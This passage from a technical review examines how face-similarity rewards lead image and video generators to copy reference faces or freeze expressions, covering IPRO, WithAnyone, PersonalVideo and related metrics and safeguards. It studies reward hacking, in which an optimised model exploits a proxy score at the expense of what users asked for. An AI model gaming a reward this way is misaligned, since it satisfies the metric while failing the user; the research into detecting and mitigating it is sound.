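The embedding also contains enough information to tell which expression a face has. In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O’Toole (2021) took a network trained only to identify people and gave it photos, taken from five viewpoints, of 58 actors making seven expressions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the expression from the network's 512 output numbers, and tested it on actors it had not seen. The classifier was right 77% of the time for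 happiness and 42% for fear, where random guessing would give 14%.

Viewpoint mattered more than expression in the same experiment. Two photos of one actor differed most when one was a full profile and the other was closer to frontal. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding about pose. We should therefore expect a similarity reward to discourage head turns even more than frowns. The evidence on lighting is less direct, but Colón and colleagues cite earlier work showing that identification networks retain information about it too.

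Group-based methods such as Flow-GRPO can amplify a difference as small as 0.08, because they scale the grades to the spread of scores in each group. If four videos score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74, the last gets the same grade as a video that scores 0.70 when the other three score 0.30. Once all the videos show the right person, the model learns mainly from the small differences in score due to expression and pose.

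### Whether anything else rewards expression

The claim that nothing else depends on expression holds when FaceSim is the whole reward. Shen and colleagues' training objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages training from changing the share of expressive outputs. This indirectly helps expressive outputs if the base model already produces many of them. But the penalty doesn't measure expression, so it would preserve stiff outputs just as well if the base model mostly produced those.

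Developers can remove the incentive to copy by adding a loss term for expression. *Gen-AFFECT* (2025), a method for generating avatars, uses two losses. The first falls as the generated face's embedding approaches that of the identity photo. The second falls as the output of an expression-recognition network approaches its output for another photo, which shows the desired expression. A face that keeps the identity photo's expression can therefore do well on the first loss but is penalised by the second.

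Another option is to combine the scores so that neither can compensate for the other. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PixelSmile*, evaluate expression editors with the harmonic mean of an expression score $S_E$ and a face similarity $S_{ID}$:

$$\frac{2\,S_E\,S_{ID}}{S_E + S_{ID}}$$

An editor that returns the source photo unchanged has $S_{ID} = 1$. If the requested expression is entirely absent, $S_E = 0$ and the combined score is 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

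How well these combinations work depends on the expression score. If that score is noisy, or if a slight change is enough to satisfy it, copying most of the reference can still be an easy way to get a high total.

### Whether training can find the copies

Training can't make an output common if the generator can't produce it. A text-to-image model that never sees the reference photo has practically no chance of producing a near-copy of the face in it. An image-to-video model receives the photo as its first frame. As Shen and colleagues note, that frame already contains the person's full identity, and the simplest way to preserve that identity is to keep showing the frame. Personalised image generators also receive the photo, and they sometimes copy it even without reward fine-tuning.

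Methods that backpropagate through the reward don't need the generator to produce a frozen video first. A linear classifier can recover expression from the embedding, so the gradient can directly favour relaxing a smile towards the expression in the photo. Reinforcement learning does need stiffer videos to appear among its samples, but a few from the base model are enough to start.

Training can cause damage without reaching a perfect copy. When Shen and colleagues trained without the KL penalty, the average FaceSim rose from 0.58 to 0.75, still far below 1, but the share of videos flagged by the judge rose from 7% to 58%. The fourth claim is therefore stricter than the argument needs. Training only has to move some distance towards the copies, and that distance depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it is constrained.

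### An invented example

A small calculation shows how the four claims work together. Suppose a user supplies a photo of a neutral face and asks for a laugh. Of the base model's videos, 30% show the wrong person, with a similarity of 0.35, and 50% show the right person laughing, with a similarity of 0.65. Another 15% show the right person with a muted smile, at 0.75, and the last 5% show a frozen face, at 0.90. These numbers are made up, but their order follows from the evidence above.

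The reward is similarity alone, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The optimal model multiplies each base share by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the similarity, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the laughing videos get a weight of $0.50 \times e^{6.5} \approx 333$ and the frozen ones $0.05 \times e^{9} \approx 405$. The frozen videos were a tenth as common as the laughing ones and are now more common.

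| Kind of video | Similarity | Base model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | 0.35 | 30% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Right person, laughing | 0.65 | 50% | 54% | 33% | 6% |
| Right person, muted | 0.75 | 15% | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Right person, frozen | 0.90 | 5% | 9% | 40% | 82% |
| Average similarity | | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward works as intended. The wrong person appears less often, and the user gets a few more good videos. With a weaker penalty, wrong-person videos almost disappear, and most of the further gain in similarity comes from replacing laughs with frozen faces. Average similarity keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a developer who watches only that number sees what looks like steady progress.

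The turning point follows from a simple rule. If $p_k$ is the share of one kind of video and $r_k$ its similarity, then

$$\frac{d \log p_k}{d(1/\beta)} = r_k - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the current average similarity. As the penalty weakens, a kind of video gains share while it scores above the average and loses share once it scores below. The laughing videos score 0.65, so their share peaks when the average reaches 0.65, which happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.4. After that, every further gain in average similarity makes them rarer.

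If only a laughing video of the right person counts as a success, the example also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. In the base model, similarity and success have a positive correlation of about 0.38, because videos of the wrong person score low on similarity. At $\beta = 0.1$, the success rate falls from the base model's 50% to 33%. Checking the reward on the base model's videos would not have revealed the problem.

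This result depends on both the base model and the reward. If the base model never produced frozen faces, 54% of the videos would still show the right person laughing at $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose instead that the base model does produce frozen faces, but the reward includes a bonus of 0.3 for a full laugh and 0.15 for a muted smile, whoever the person is. At the same $\beta$, the share of videos showing the right person laughing rises to 79%, and the frozen share stays at 5%. This assumes that the bonus measures laughter perfectly, which no real expression score does.

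### What expression editors show

If the example is right, likeness and expression should improve together at first and conflict later. Comparisons between existing editors are roughly consistent with this. Hua and colleagues tested editors that let the user set the strength of an expression, and measured how similar the edited face was to the original by averaging scores from three face-recognition networks. K-Slider had the highest similarity they reported, 0.80, but in a test with six expressions, the strength of its expressions had almost no correlation with the strength requested. In the same test, the correlation was 0.56 for SliderEdit, which had a similarity of 0.74, and 0.81 for their own editor, PixelSmile, which had a similarity of 0.65.

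General-purpose editors didn't show such a consistent trade-off. Seedream and Nano Banana Pro had almost the same similarity, at 0.72 and 0.71, but a vision-language model judged that Seedream produced the requested expression in 53% of cases on the six-expression test, compared with 84% for Nano Banana Pro. FLUX-Klein did badly on both measures, with a similarity of 0.41 and an accuracy of 45%. These results show that an editor can improve expression without giving up likeness, but because they compare different products and not one model before and after training on a reward, they don't show how often a similarity reward causes the trade-off.

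### A score that favours too much movement

Rewarding a match between output and input can encourage exaggerated movement instead of stillness. Sync-C, a common score for talking-head videos, measures how well the lips match the soundtrack. *FantasyTalking2* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that Sync-C tends to give higher scores to exaggerated mouth movements, while people consistently prefer natural speech. On a test set of about 1,000 videos labelled by people, Sync-C agreed with the human labels for lip movement 72% of the time, even with its threshold chosen to suit the test. The paper's own multimodal model, trained on human judgements, agreed 87% of the time.

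In their comparison of five video generators, HunyuanAvatar scored higher than FantasyTalking on Sync-C (4.37 against 3.15), but 24 participants rated FantasyTalking's lip movement higher on average (6.81 out of 10 against 6.29). By Skalse and colleagues' definition, such a reversal makes a proxy hackable.

The first of the four claims fails here, because a video with exaggerated mouth movements may get a higher Sync-C score than a real recording of a person speaking. A generator trained hard on Sync-C would probably learn to exaggerate mouth movements, which would be reward hacking but not over-adherence. Xue and colleagues describe a similar problem in photo editing, where scores for matching the text can favour grotesquely exaggerated expressions, even at the expense of the person's identity.

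## Rigid faces in videos trained on an identity reward

Shen and colleagues at Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology made the most direct measurement of over-adherence in video. Their method, IPRO, fine-tunes image-to-video generators on a face-similarity reward. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at CVPR in 2026. Besides measuring likeness, they counted the videos in which the face had become unnaturally rigid, and repeated the count after removing each of the method's two safeguards.

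### How IPRO trains a generator

The training clips are real internet videos with small faces. In each clip, the largest face fits within 100 by 100 pixels, and at least 40% of the frames contain a detectable face. Shen and colleagues compute the ArcFace embeddings of these faces in advance.

The generator makes each training video from pure noise in eight steps, and training backpropagates the gradient of the ArcFace score through the last four. A run consists of 100 updates with 64 videos each.

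Starting from noise matters because ordinary supervised training gives the network a real video with noise added, so it never has to correct its own earlier errors. On the larger of the study's two open generators, adding a face-similarity loss to supervised training raised FaceSim from 0.578 to 0.639, while IPRO reached 0.694.

IPRO has two safeguards, the KL penalty and a pool of all the faces in the real clip. Earlier methods compared each generated frame either with the reference photo, which encourages copy-paste, or with the real frame from the same moment of the clip. IPRO compares each generated frame with every face in the pool and averages the results.

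Shen and colleagues tested three generators on 600 scenes with small faces and measured FaceSim between the generated frames and the input image. The dynamic degree in the table comes from VBench's separate set of test images.

| Generator | FaceSim before | FaceSim after | Dynamic degree before | Dynamic degree after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house model | 0.477 | 0.696 | 8.93 | 8.31 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 0.379 | 0.546 | 27.79 | 27.26 |
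| Wan 2.2 A14B | 0.578 | 0.694 | 19.45 | 19.17 |

Likeness improved a great deal, and movement fell by 7% for the in-house model and by 2% or less for the other two. Shen and colleagues also scored the A14B model with CurricularFace, a face-recognition network not used in the training. Its score rose from 0.581 to 0.699, about as much as its ArcFace score, so the generator had not merely learned a quirk of ArcFace. But this check can't rule out copying, because a copied face would score well on both networks.

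### Likeness against rigidity

For the A14B model, Shen and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that Google released in 2025, to judge whether each generated video was over-optimised for resemblance. The hacking rate is the share of "yes" answers.

| Version | FaceSim | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.578 | 7% |
| IPRO without the KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| IPRO without the face pool | 0.739 | 52% |
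| Full IPRO | 0.694 | 10% |

Anyone who chose among the three trained versions by FaceSim would pick the one with the most rigid faces. Training without the penalty raised the hacking rate by 51 percentage points. The full method raised it by only 3 points and kept two thirds of the gain in similarity. Most of the rise in hacking therefore came with the last third of that gain, much as in the invented example of the previous section.

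If the judge evaluated all 600 videos, the rise from 7% to 10% means 18 more flagged videos, which could be due to chance, but rates of 52% and 58% are too high to be explained that way.

A second experiment varied the strength of the penalty. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

and the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ plays the part of $\beta$, up to a constant factor. Shen and colleagues tried four ratios, with the face pool in place each time:

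| $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ | FaceSim | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.694 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 9% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 lowered FaceSim by less than 0.03 and cut the hacking rate by 42 points. Raising it from 10 to 100 lowered FaceSim by twice as much and cut the hacking rate by only one more point. Shen and colleagues chose a ratio of 10. They reported the method's hacking rate on the same test that informed this choice, so the 10% they reported may be slightly too low. They didn't test any ratio between 1 and 10, so it is unclear whether the faces stiffen gradually or suddenly.

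In both tables, the hacking rate stays near the base model's up to a FaceSim of 0.69 and exceeds 50% at 0.72 and above. Cheng and colleagues' average for two real photos of one person, 0.68, is just below this jump. This may be partly luck, because frames of one video share a camera and lighting, which raises their similarity, while small, blurry faces probably lower it.

The results also suggest that training only the late generation steps does not protect the motion, because the run with a hacking rate of 58% trained only those steps too. The late steps control fine detail, and a smile is a fine detail in a face less than 100 pixels wide.

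We also don't know what longer training would do. The average face score on the training clips was still rising at step 200, twice the length of the runs Shen and colleagues describe, but they give no hacking rate at that step.

### The pool has a single target

The pool might seem to reward a range of expressions, since it compares each generated frame with many real ones. But the averaging reduces them all to one target. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of generated frame $i$ and $e_j$ that of real frame $j$, all scaled to length 1, and let $F$ be the number of real frames. The score of frame $i$ is

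$$s_i = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} u_i \cdot e_j = u_i \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} e_j$$

Comparing a frame with the whole pool therefore gives the same result as comparing it with the mean embedding $m$. The reward for the video is the average of $s_i$ over its frames. Each frame scores highest when its embedding points in the direction of $m$, whatever the other frames look like, so the video with the highest possible reward has the same embedding in every frame. Its reward is $\|m\|$, the length of $m$.

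The real clip earns less than that. Its frames score $m \cdot m = \|m\|^2$ on average, and $\|m\|$ is below 1 whenever the faces in the clip differ. Perhaps no actual face has an embedding that points exactly along $m$, but a frozen video can still earn at least as much as the real clip. At least one real frame scores the average or higher, and the video can repeat that frame from start to finish.

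Suppose a woman has a neutral face in 80% of a clip's frames and laughs in the other 20%. Suppose also that two frames with the same expression have a similarity of 1, while a neutral and a laughing frame have a similarity of 0.85, which is close to what Peña and colleagues' distances imply for happiness. If the reward uses only a neutral first frame, a neutral face scores 1 and a laughing one 0.85. If it averages over the pool, they score 0.97 and 0.88. This reduces the advantage of staying neutral from 0.15 to 0.09, but a video that stays neutral throughout still scores 0.97, higher than the real clip's 0.95.

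The advantage depends on how common each expression is. If the woman laughed in half the frames, the two expressions would score the same, and if she laughed in most of them, the reward would favour constant laughter. The pool is therefore most useful when the first frame is unlike most of the clip. If a man's eyes are shut in the first frame and open afterwards, the mean embedding mostly reflects his face with open eyes.

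The hacking rate of 58% fits this analysis, because that run had the pool and lacked only the penalty. The faces stuck to the input image instead of settling on some other fixed expression because the generator receives the first frame but not the pool. A face that stays close to the first frame is a safe guess at the average of a clip that begins with it.

The analysis also suggests why the two safeguards worked so much better together. Under the formula for the optimal model, the growth of frozen faces relative to laughing ones depends on the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. The pool reduces that difference, and the penalty raises $\beta$. If that is all the pool does, a heavier penalty might achieve the same result without it. Shen and colleagues do not report a run that tests this, or a run with neither safeguard. They do not specify which reward replaced the pool in the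 run that scored 52%, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pool.

Comparing each generated frame with the real frame from the same moment doesn't favor a still face, because the real footage then scores a perfect 1. Shen and colleagues reject this comparison because in supervised training the generated frame is already so close to the real one that little remains to learn. That objection doesn't apply to IPRO, which generates its videos from noise, but a natural smile that came half a second late would lower the score. Another option would be to keep the pool and also compare how much the embeddings vary within each video. A frozen face would then score lower because its embeddings wouldn't vary.

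### How far to trust the hacking rate

The figures above all depend on one model, Gemini, answering one yes-or-no question. Its instructions are to look for "signs of 'reward hacking' in the context of facial consistency optimization" and to check, among other things, whether the face seems frozen, whether the amount of facial motion suits the content, and whether any blending or warping points to enforced similarity.

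This wording encourages the judge to answer yes, because it names the fault, says what kind of training causes it and describes the symptoms. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements either, so a hacking rate of 58% can't be read as the share of videos that people would find stiff. The differences between versions are more reliable, since the judge got the same instructions for all of them. A bias towards yes would also have raised the rate for the base model's videos, which was only 7%.

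The differences could still be misleading. Some yes answers may be responses to warped or smoothed faces rather than stiff ones. The written instructions also leave out the prompt that produced the video, so if a woman's face barely moves, the judge can't take into account that the user asked her to laugh. And a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how stiff a face is. If the faces stiffened slightly from one setting to the next, many could cross the judge's threshold at about the same point, which would exaggerate the jump between the ratios of 10 and 1.

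*Aura* (2026), a method for videos with several subjects, uses a more informative judge. The judge receives the video, the text description and the reference images, and gives each subject two marks from 1 to 5, with a short reason. One mark is for identity and the other is for "Hard Copy", meaning a subject that looks pasted in and doesn't fit the video's lighting, pose or surroundings. A video can therefore do well on identity and badly on copying.

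The other measurements in the IPRO study cannot supply the missing evidence. FaceSim compares the output with the input image, so it rises with the copying that the pool is meant to discourage. The difference between 0.754 and 0.694 may partly reflect lost likeness and partly more varied expressions.

Dynamic degree is a poor measure of expression because a person can walk across the scene with a frozen face, and because a face of 100 by 100 pixels covers less than 1% of a widescreen frame 960 pixels high. Shen and colleagues report the dynamic degree of the full method but not of the two versions with high hacking rates, so we can't check whether the score would have revealed the problem.

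A study with 96 volunteers and 50 images from the small-face set compared the full method, IPRO, with the base model. Each volunteer saw the input image with a video from each model, in random order. The volunteers preferred IPRO for identity and rated the two about equally on visual quality, match to the prompt and amount of movement. This is good evidence that the full method does no obvious harm, although none of the questions was about expression. The study left out the versions without the penalty or the pool, so people have not confirmed that those videos look worse.

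The hacking rates also cover only the A14B model. The other two generators, the in-house model and Wan 2.2 5B, gained more FaceSim, but nobody has reported how rigid their faces became.

### Adding a second reward

Li, Qiu and colleagues had run into a similar problem a year earlier in *PersonalVideo* (2024), which fine-tunes a text-to-video generator on a few photos of one person so that it can show that person in any scene. Their identity reward compares a random frame of each generated video with the photos. When they used this reward alone, the videos had less movement and matched their prompts less well.

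They therefore added a semantic reward, which uses HPS to score how well several frames of a video match the prompt, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The generator loses reward when these proportions differ from those of the base model's video for the same prompt and starting noise.

| Version | Face similarity (×100) | Dynamic degree | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
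| Full method | 61.05 | 17.85 | 28.59 |
| Without the semantic reward | 61.08 | 13.22 | 26.38 |
| Without extra training prompts | 56.40 | 16.3 | 24.10 |
| Identity weights active at every step | 62.37 | 13.93 | 26.95 |

The semantic reward restored movement without any loss of likeness, whereas in IPRO each safeguard lowered FaceSim. Losing movement in *PersonalVideo* had apparently not improved likeness, at least as measured by the face-recognition network used for testing, which differs from the one in the reward. The loss may have come from training on a handful of still photos and not from exploiting the score. The last row looks more like a trade-off between likeness and movement. The full method switches its identity weights on only for the last quarter of the generation steps, and leaving them on throughout raised similarity by 1.3 points but lowered dynamic degree by almost 4.

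The semantic reward is an odd way to keep videos faithful to their prompts. Because it uses proportions, lowering every frame's score by the same amount doesn't change the reward. It does change when the scores stop varying from frame to frame, as they would in a frozen video, so its effect on movement is easier to explain than its effect on faithfulness to prompts. *PersonalVideo* gives no scores for the generator before training, so the table can't show how much the full method reduced movement.

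*ID-Crafter* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator for videos with several people, using group-based reinforcement learning. It combined rewards for face similarity, likeness of the whole subject, aesthetic quality, and how natural the video looked to a vision-language model. Training raised face similarity from 58.1 to 66.1 on a scale of 100. The scores for motion fell from 38.0 to 36.5, for matching the prompt from 64.1 to 62.2, and for naturalness from 71.1 to 69.2, even though naturalness was part of the reward.

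When Pan and colleagues removed the naturalness reward, face similarity rose further, to 69.3, and the aesthetic score also rose. A separate measure of visual quality fell, and the overall benchmark score dropped to 53.0, below the 54.3 measured before reinforcement learning. They interpret this as reward hacking. Another of their runs fits the trade-off less well. Removing both the aesthetic and naturalness rewards gave a face similarity of 63.5, lower than with both in place, but if the argument for copying were right, it should have risen.

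A stricter remedy is to specify what each frame should look like. In *MoCha*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to replace one character in a video with another. Their reward is the ArcFace similarity to the reference images. They worried that the model would paste those images in, so they add a penalty for every pixel that differs from a target video. For much of their data, a game engine renders the same scene twice, with two characters making identical movements, so the right expression at every moment is known. The penalty for a frozen face would then offset its gain in similarity. They show sample pictures of the improved likeness but no measurements of copying with and without the pixel penalty. Most uses of an image-to-video generator have no such target video, because many different videos can suit the same prompt.

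Other teams have changed where the identity score comes from. In Identity-GRPO, Liu and colleagues train the reward model on human judgements of whether characters stay the same across frames, and report an 18.9% improvement in identity consistency. People can recognise a friend who is laughing, so a reward learned from their judgements may tolerate changes of expression better than ArcFace does, but we can't tell from the improvement in consistency whether it did.

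*AnyID* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements to address copying more directly. Annotators compare two videos on identity and on how well they follow the prompt, and a pair enters the training set only if the same video wins on both. A video with a frozen face that ignores the prompt therefore can't be the preferred one. Training on 1,000 pairs with DPO raised the score for matching the described appearance from 80.8 to 86.6 and the identity score from 72.6 to 73.2. Because the gain in identity was so small, the experiment hardly tests whether the method would prevent rigid faces under the pressure to match identity that produced them in IPRO.

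Their comparison with other generators also shows how copying can distort a benchmark. SkyReels-A2 scored highest for keeping clothes, hair and background consistent with the reference, with 78 and 80 on two measures, compared with 69 and 70 for AnyID. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to copy-paste. SkyReels-A2 scored only 50 for matching the appearance described in the prompt and 54 for matching the background, compared with 87 and 85 for AnyID, though it nearly matched AnyID on following the prompt's movements.

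For faces, Wang and colleagues averaged the similarity over five references of each person, taken from different angles. SkyReels-A2 lost its lead on that measure, scoring 69 against AnyID's 73, as we would expect if copying a single picture no longer earns the highest score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AnyID could use all five references while its rivals received one. The study tested SkyReels-A2 but did not train it on these scores, so the result is evidence of a flaw in measuring similarity to a single reference, which a generator trained on that measure could learn to exploit.

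## Copied faces and subjects in personalised images

Personalisation means making new pictures of a particular person, pet or object from one or more photos of it. A user might supply a portrait and ask for the same person singing on a stage, or supply pictures of a dog and a toy robot and ask for both on a beach. Only the subject has to stay the same, so there is even less need than in video to keep the reference's expression, head angle or lighting. But personalised generators often copy the reference face into the new scene almost unchanged.

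Researchers can measure this copying without an automated judge like the one used for the video hacking rate. They can give the generator one of two real photos of a person and check which photo its output resembles more.

### Measuring copying with a second photo

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Image Personalization with High-fidelity Identity Preservation*, used such a measure to test their method, FlashFace. For each of 200 people, they set one photo aside as a target and kept four as references. They then calculated

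$$\text{Paste} = \text{Sim}_{\text{Ref}} - \text{Sim}_{\text{Target}}$$

where $\text{Sim}_{\text{Ref}}$ is the generated face's highest similarity to any of the references and $\text{Sim}_{\text{Target}}$ is its similarity to the target. A generator that has worked out what the person looks like should resemble both about equally. InstantID, an earlier method, scored 68.6 and 52.6 on a scale of 100, so its Paste was 16.0. FlashFace scored 63.7 and 56.1, for a Paste of 7.6.

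That comparison favours FlashFace, which used all four references while InstantID received one. With a single reference, FlashFace's Paste was 9.8 and its similarity to the target was 40.1. It still copied less than InstantID, but its images also resembled the person less.

Paste has another weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of photos. A perfect copy scores 50 if the two real photos have a similarity of 50, but only 20 if they have a similarity of 80. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, corrected for this in MultiID-Bench, a set of 435 test cases with one to four people each. Every case has reference photos, a real target picture of the same people and a prompt describing that picture. The copy-paste score converts the similarities into angles and divides by the angle between the two real photos:

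$$M_{\text{CP}} = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

Here $g$ is the generated face, $t$ the target and $r$ the reference, and each $\theta$ is the angle between two embeddings. A small constant prevents division by zero. A copy of the reference scores 1, a copy of the target scores −1, and a face equally far from both scores 0.

On the single-person cases, InstantID's images had an average similarity of 0.464 to the target and 0.734 to the reference, or angles of 62.4 and 42.8 degrees. The two real photos had an average similarity of 0.521 to each other, or 58.6 degrees, so the score is about $(62.4 - 42.8)/58.6 = 0.33$. Xu and colleagues, who averaged over individual images, reported 0.337.

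The table gives some of their other single-person results. WithAnyone is their own generator, and UNO and UMO are general personalisation systems.

| System | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
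| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| UNO | 0.304 | 0.428 | 0.141 |

The real photos differ in pose, expression, makeup and light, and their average similarity of 0.521 is even lower than the 0.677 that Cheng and colleagues measured. No single number therefore marks the point where likeness becomes suspicious. Within one benchmark, though, the average for real pairs is a useful yardstick. Eleven of the 15 systems that Xu and colleagues tested produced faces closer to the reference than a real second photo was, but none produced faces that close to the target.

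Xu and colleagues use similarity to the target as their main measure of identity because, they argue, it penalises copying. The first row of the table shows that this protection is weak, since an exact copy of the reference scores 0.521, higher than every generator they tested. A developer who used only this measure could still end up with a system that copies, so developers also need the copy-paste score.

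The copy-paste score is also misleading on its own, because a stranger's face is about equally far from the target and reference photos and so scores near 0. UNO's low score is partly due to weak likeness. Xu and colleagues therefore rank systems on copying only if their similarity to the target is high enough (above 0.40 for single-person pictures). GPT-4o's results on pictures of three or four people, many of them from television series, were an accidental test of the score. Its faces were close to both the target (0.445) and the reference (0.484), but its copy-paste score was only 0.048. The actors were probably in its training data, because it once added a character from the series who was in none of the reference photos.

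Ten people also ranked generated pictures for copying, and their rankings correlated moderately with the score, at 0.44, compared with 0.33 for identity. The score is also a weak measure of whether a face has the expression a user asked for. Xu and colleagues told their captioning model to describe clothing, actions and posture, but not expressions, so most prompts probably don't specify an expression.

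### How ordinary training teaches copying

Many of these systems copy the reference image even without reward fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction training, which developers use because they rarely have several photos of the same person. They crop the face out of a training picture, give it to the generator as the reference, and train the generator to reproduce the whole picture. The target picture therefore contains the same face as the reference, with the same expression and lighting, so copying that face is the easiest way to reduce the error.

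Zhang and colleagues had made the same diagnosis, and one of their experiments supports it. FlashFace's similarity to the reference was 82.0 when they trained it on cropped faces and 63.7 when they trained it on different photos of each person. They present the higher figure as proof that their network preserves detail, but it could equally be a sign of copying. They don't report similarity to the target, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

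To avoid the problem, Xu and colleagues collected about a million photos of some 3,000 celebrities, along with 500,000 group photos in which those celebrities appear. WithAnyone first learns by reconstruction for 60,000 steps. For the next 30,000 steps, half of the examples use one photo of a person as the reference and a different photo of that person as the target. In these examples, copying the reference gives the wrong expression and head angle, so the generator has to use what the two photos have in common.

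Training also includes a face-similarity loss, $1 - \cos(g,t)$, which compares the generated face with the target. During reconstruction this loss favours copying too, because the reference is a crop of the target. On the paired examples it doesn't, since a copy of the reference no longer has the highest possible similarity. Another loss pushes the generated face away from those of thousands of other people, which keeps the likeness from becoming generic.

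To isolate the effect of the pairs, Xu and colleagues compared two versions that had the same initial training. One then continued with reconstruction, and the other switched to paired examples. On pictures of two people, the paired version had a lower copy-paste score (0.161 versus 0.239) and was less similar to the reference (0.551 versus 0.625), but similarity to the target was practically the same (0.405 and 0.406). The reconstruction version's extra resemblance to the reference therefore did not improve the likeness, at least as measured against the target photo.

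*AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) reports a more detailed test on pictures of three or four people. The system places each reference face on a blank canvas where it should appear, which makes copying especially easy. The table shows the results as Yuan added components to the system.

| Version | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces placed on a canvas | 0.486 | 0.821 | 0.483 |
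| + identity signal in every layer | 0.494 | 0.836 | 0.518 |
| + swapped and degraded references | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.071 |
| + face-similarity loss (full method) | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.186 |
| Full method without the identity signal | 0.365 | 0.583 | 0.276 |

The first two versions were trained on reconstruction alone, with no similarity loss, and they copied more than any system in the previous table. When the prompt asked for a line drawing, the face still looked like a photograph stuck onto the paper. Swapping in other photos of the same person, and blurring or recolouring the references, almost eliminated the copying but also removed most of the likeness, because reconstruction error gave the generator little information about which features two photos of one person share.

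The face-similarity loss restored the likeness but also some of the copying. In Yuan's formula, the loss compares the output with the face from the target picture even when the generator has received a swapped one, so it has the same advantage as the loss in WithAnyone. The identity signal increased copying when the training rewarded exact reproduction, and reduced it once the training rewarded recognising the person across photos.

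### Does copying without a reward count as reward hacking?

In reconstruction training, the copied face is the right answer to every training example. The generator fails later, when a user supplies a portrait and wants a different picture, because the examples never include a request to change the face. The fault is therefore in the training data, though it would look like reward hacking if we counted any training loss as a proxy reward with the sign reversed.

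If a user asks for a picture of a woman laughing, a similarity reward will score a copy of her portrait with the same expression above a good picture of her laughing. Over-adherence can come from the training pairs or from the reward, but only over-adherence caused by the reward is reward hacking in the sense used here. Developers can correct the first kind with better pairs of photos, but the second requires changing the reward or limiting how strongly training optimises for it.

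Reinforcement learning can also increase copying that a generator already learned from reconstruction training. A high copy-paste score after reward fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused the copying, unless we know how much the generator copied before fine-tuning.

UMO allows a rough comparison of this kind. It fine-tunes an existing generator with ReFL, using a reward that matches each generated face to a reference and scores their similarity. Xu and colleagues don't specify which version of UMO they tested, but one version is built on UNO. If they tested that version, reward training raised the copy-paste score from 0.141 to 0.359. The rise would be about the same if UMO had started from OmniGen2, another general system that accepts reference pictures, which scored 0.142.

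Compared with UNO, the reward also improved the likeness. The average similarities imply that the generated faces moved about 10 degrees closer to the target and 22 degrees closer to the reference. Some of the movement toward the reference was inevitable, since a better likeness resembles every photo of the person more. But WithAnyone reached the same similarity to the target as UMO with less than half the copy-paste score, so a likeness this good did not require as much copying as UMO did.

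### A reward for faces alone

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to apply reward fine-tuning to this task, in *ID-Aligner*. They used one reward for face similarity between the output and the reference, and another for attractive pictures and intact bodies. To train a reward model to recognise deformed bodies, they extracted poses from real photos, twisted the limbs at random and generated people in the resulting positions.

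They started from IP-Adapter, a common add-on that feeds a reference face into Stable Diffusion, and tested two sizes of the underlying generator.

| Generator | Face similarity before | Face similarity after | Match to prompt before | Match to prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.512 | 0.619 | 24.5 | 23.7 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that making the generator concentrate on identity causes it to follow the prompt somewhat less closely. The smaller generator started with higher similarity to the reference, gained less, and lost more of its match to the prompt. We would expect this if the early gains in similarity come from drawing the right person and the later ones from copying the photo. But two generators are too few to establish the pattern, and these two differ in much more than their starting similarity.

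The aesthetic reward did not prevent the loss. It raised the smaller generator's aesthetic score from 5.54 to 5.59, but a well-lit portrait with natural limbs can score well even if the person isn't doing what the prompt describes. The study didn't hold back a photo of each person, so it can't show how much of the gain in similarity came from copying.

### Adding rewards for the prompt

Objects and animals need a different similarity score because human face recognition doesn't apply to them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *PSR*, use DINO, a general-purpose image network. DINO scores for whole pictures can be misleading. In one of their examples, an output with the wrong bag scored higher because its background matched the reference photo. They therefore run an object detector on both pictures, crop out each subject and average the similarities of the matching crops.

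When they trained on this reward alone, the generator tended to copy and paste its subjects. They then combined it with two others:

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{subject}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{prompt}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{aesthetic}}$$

A vision-language model supplies the prompt reward, and HPSv3 supplies the aesthetic reward. Wang and colleagues say that combining the rewards effectively mitigates the hacking, and they support this with a set of sample pictures. They report no copy-paste score for either run, and no other figures for the run with the subject reward alone.

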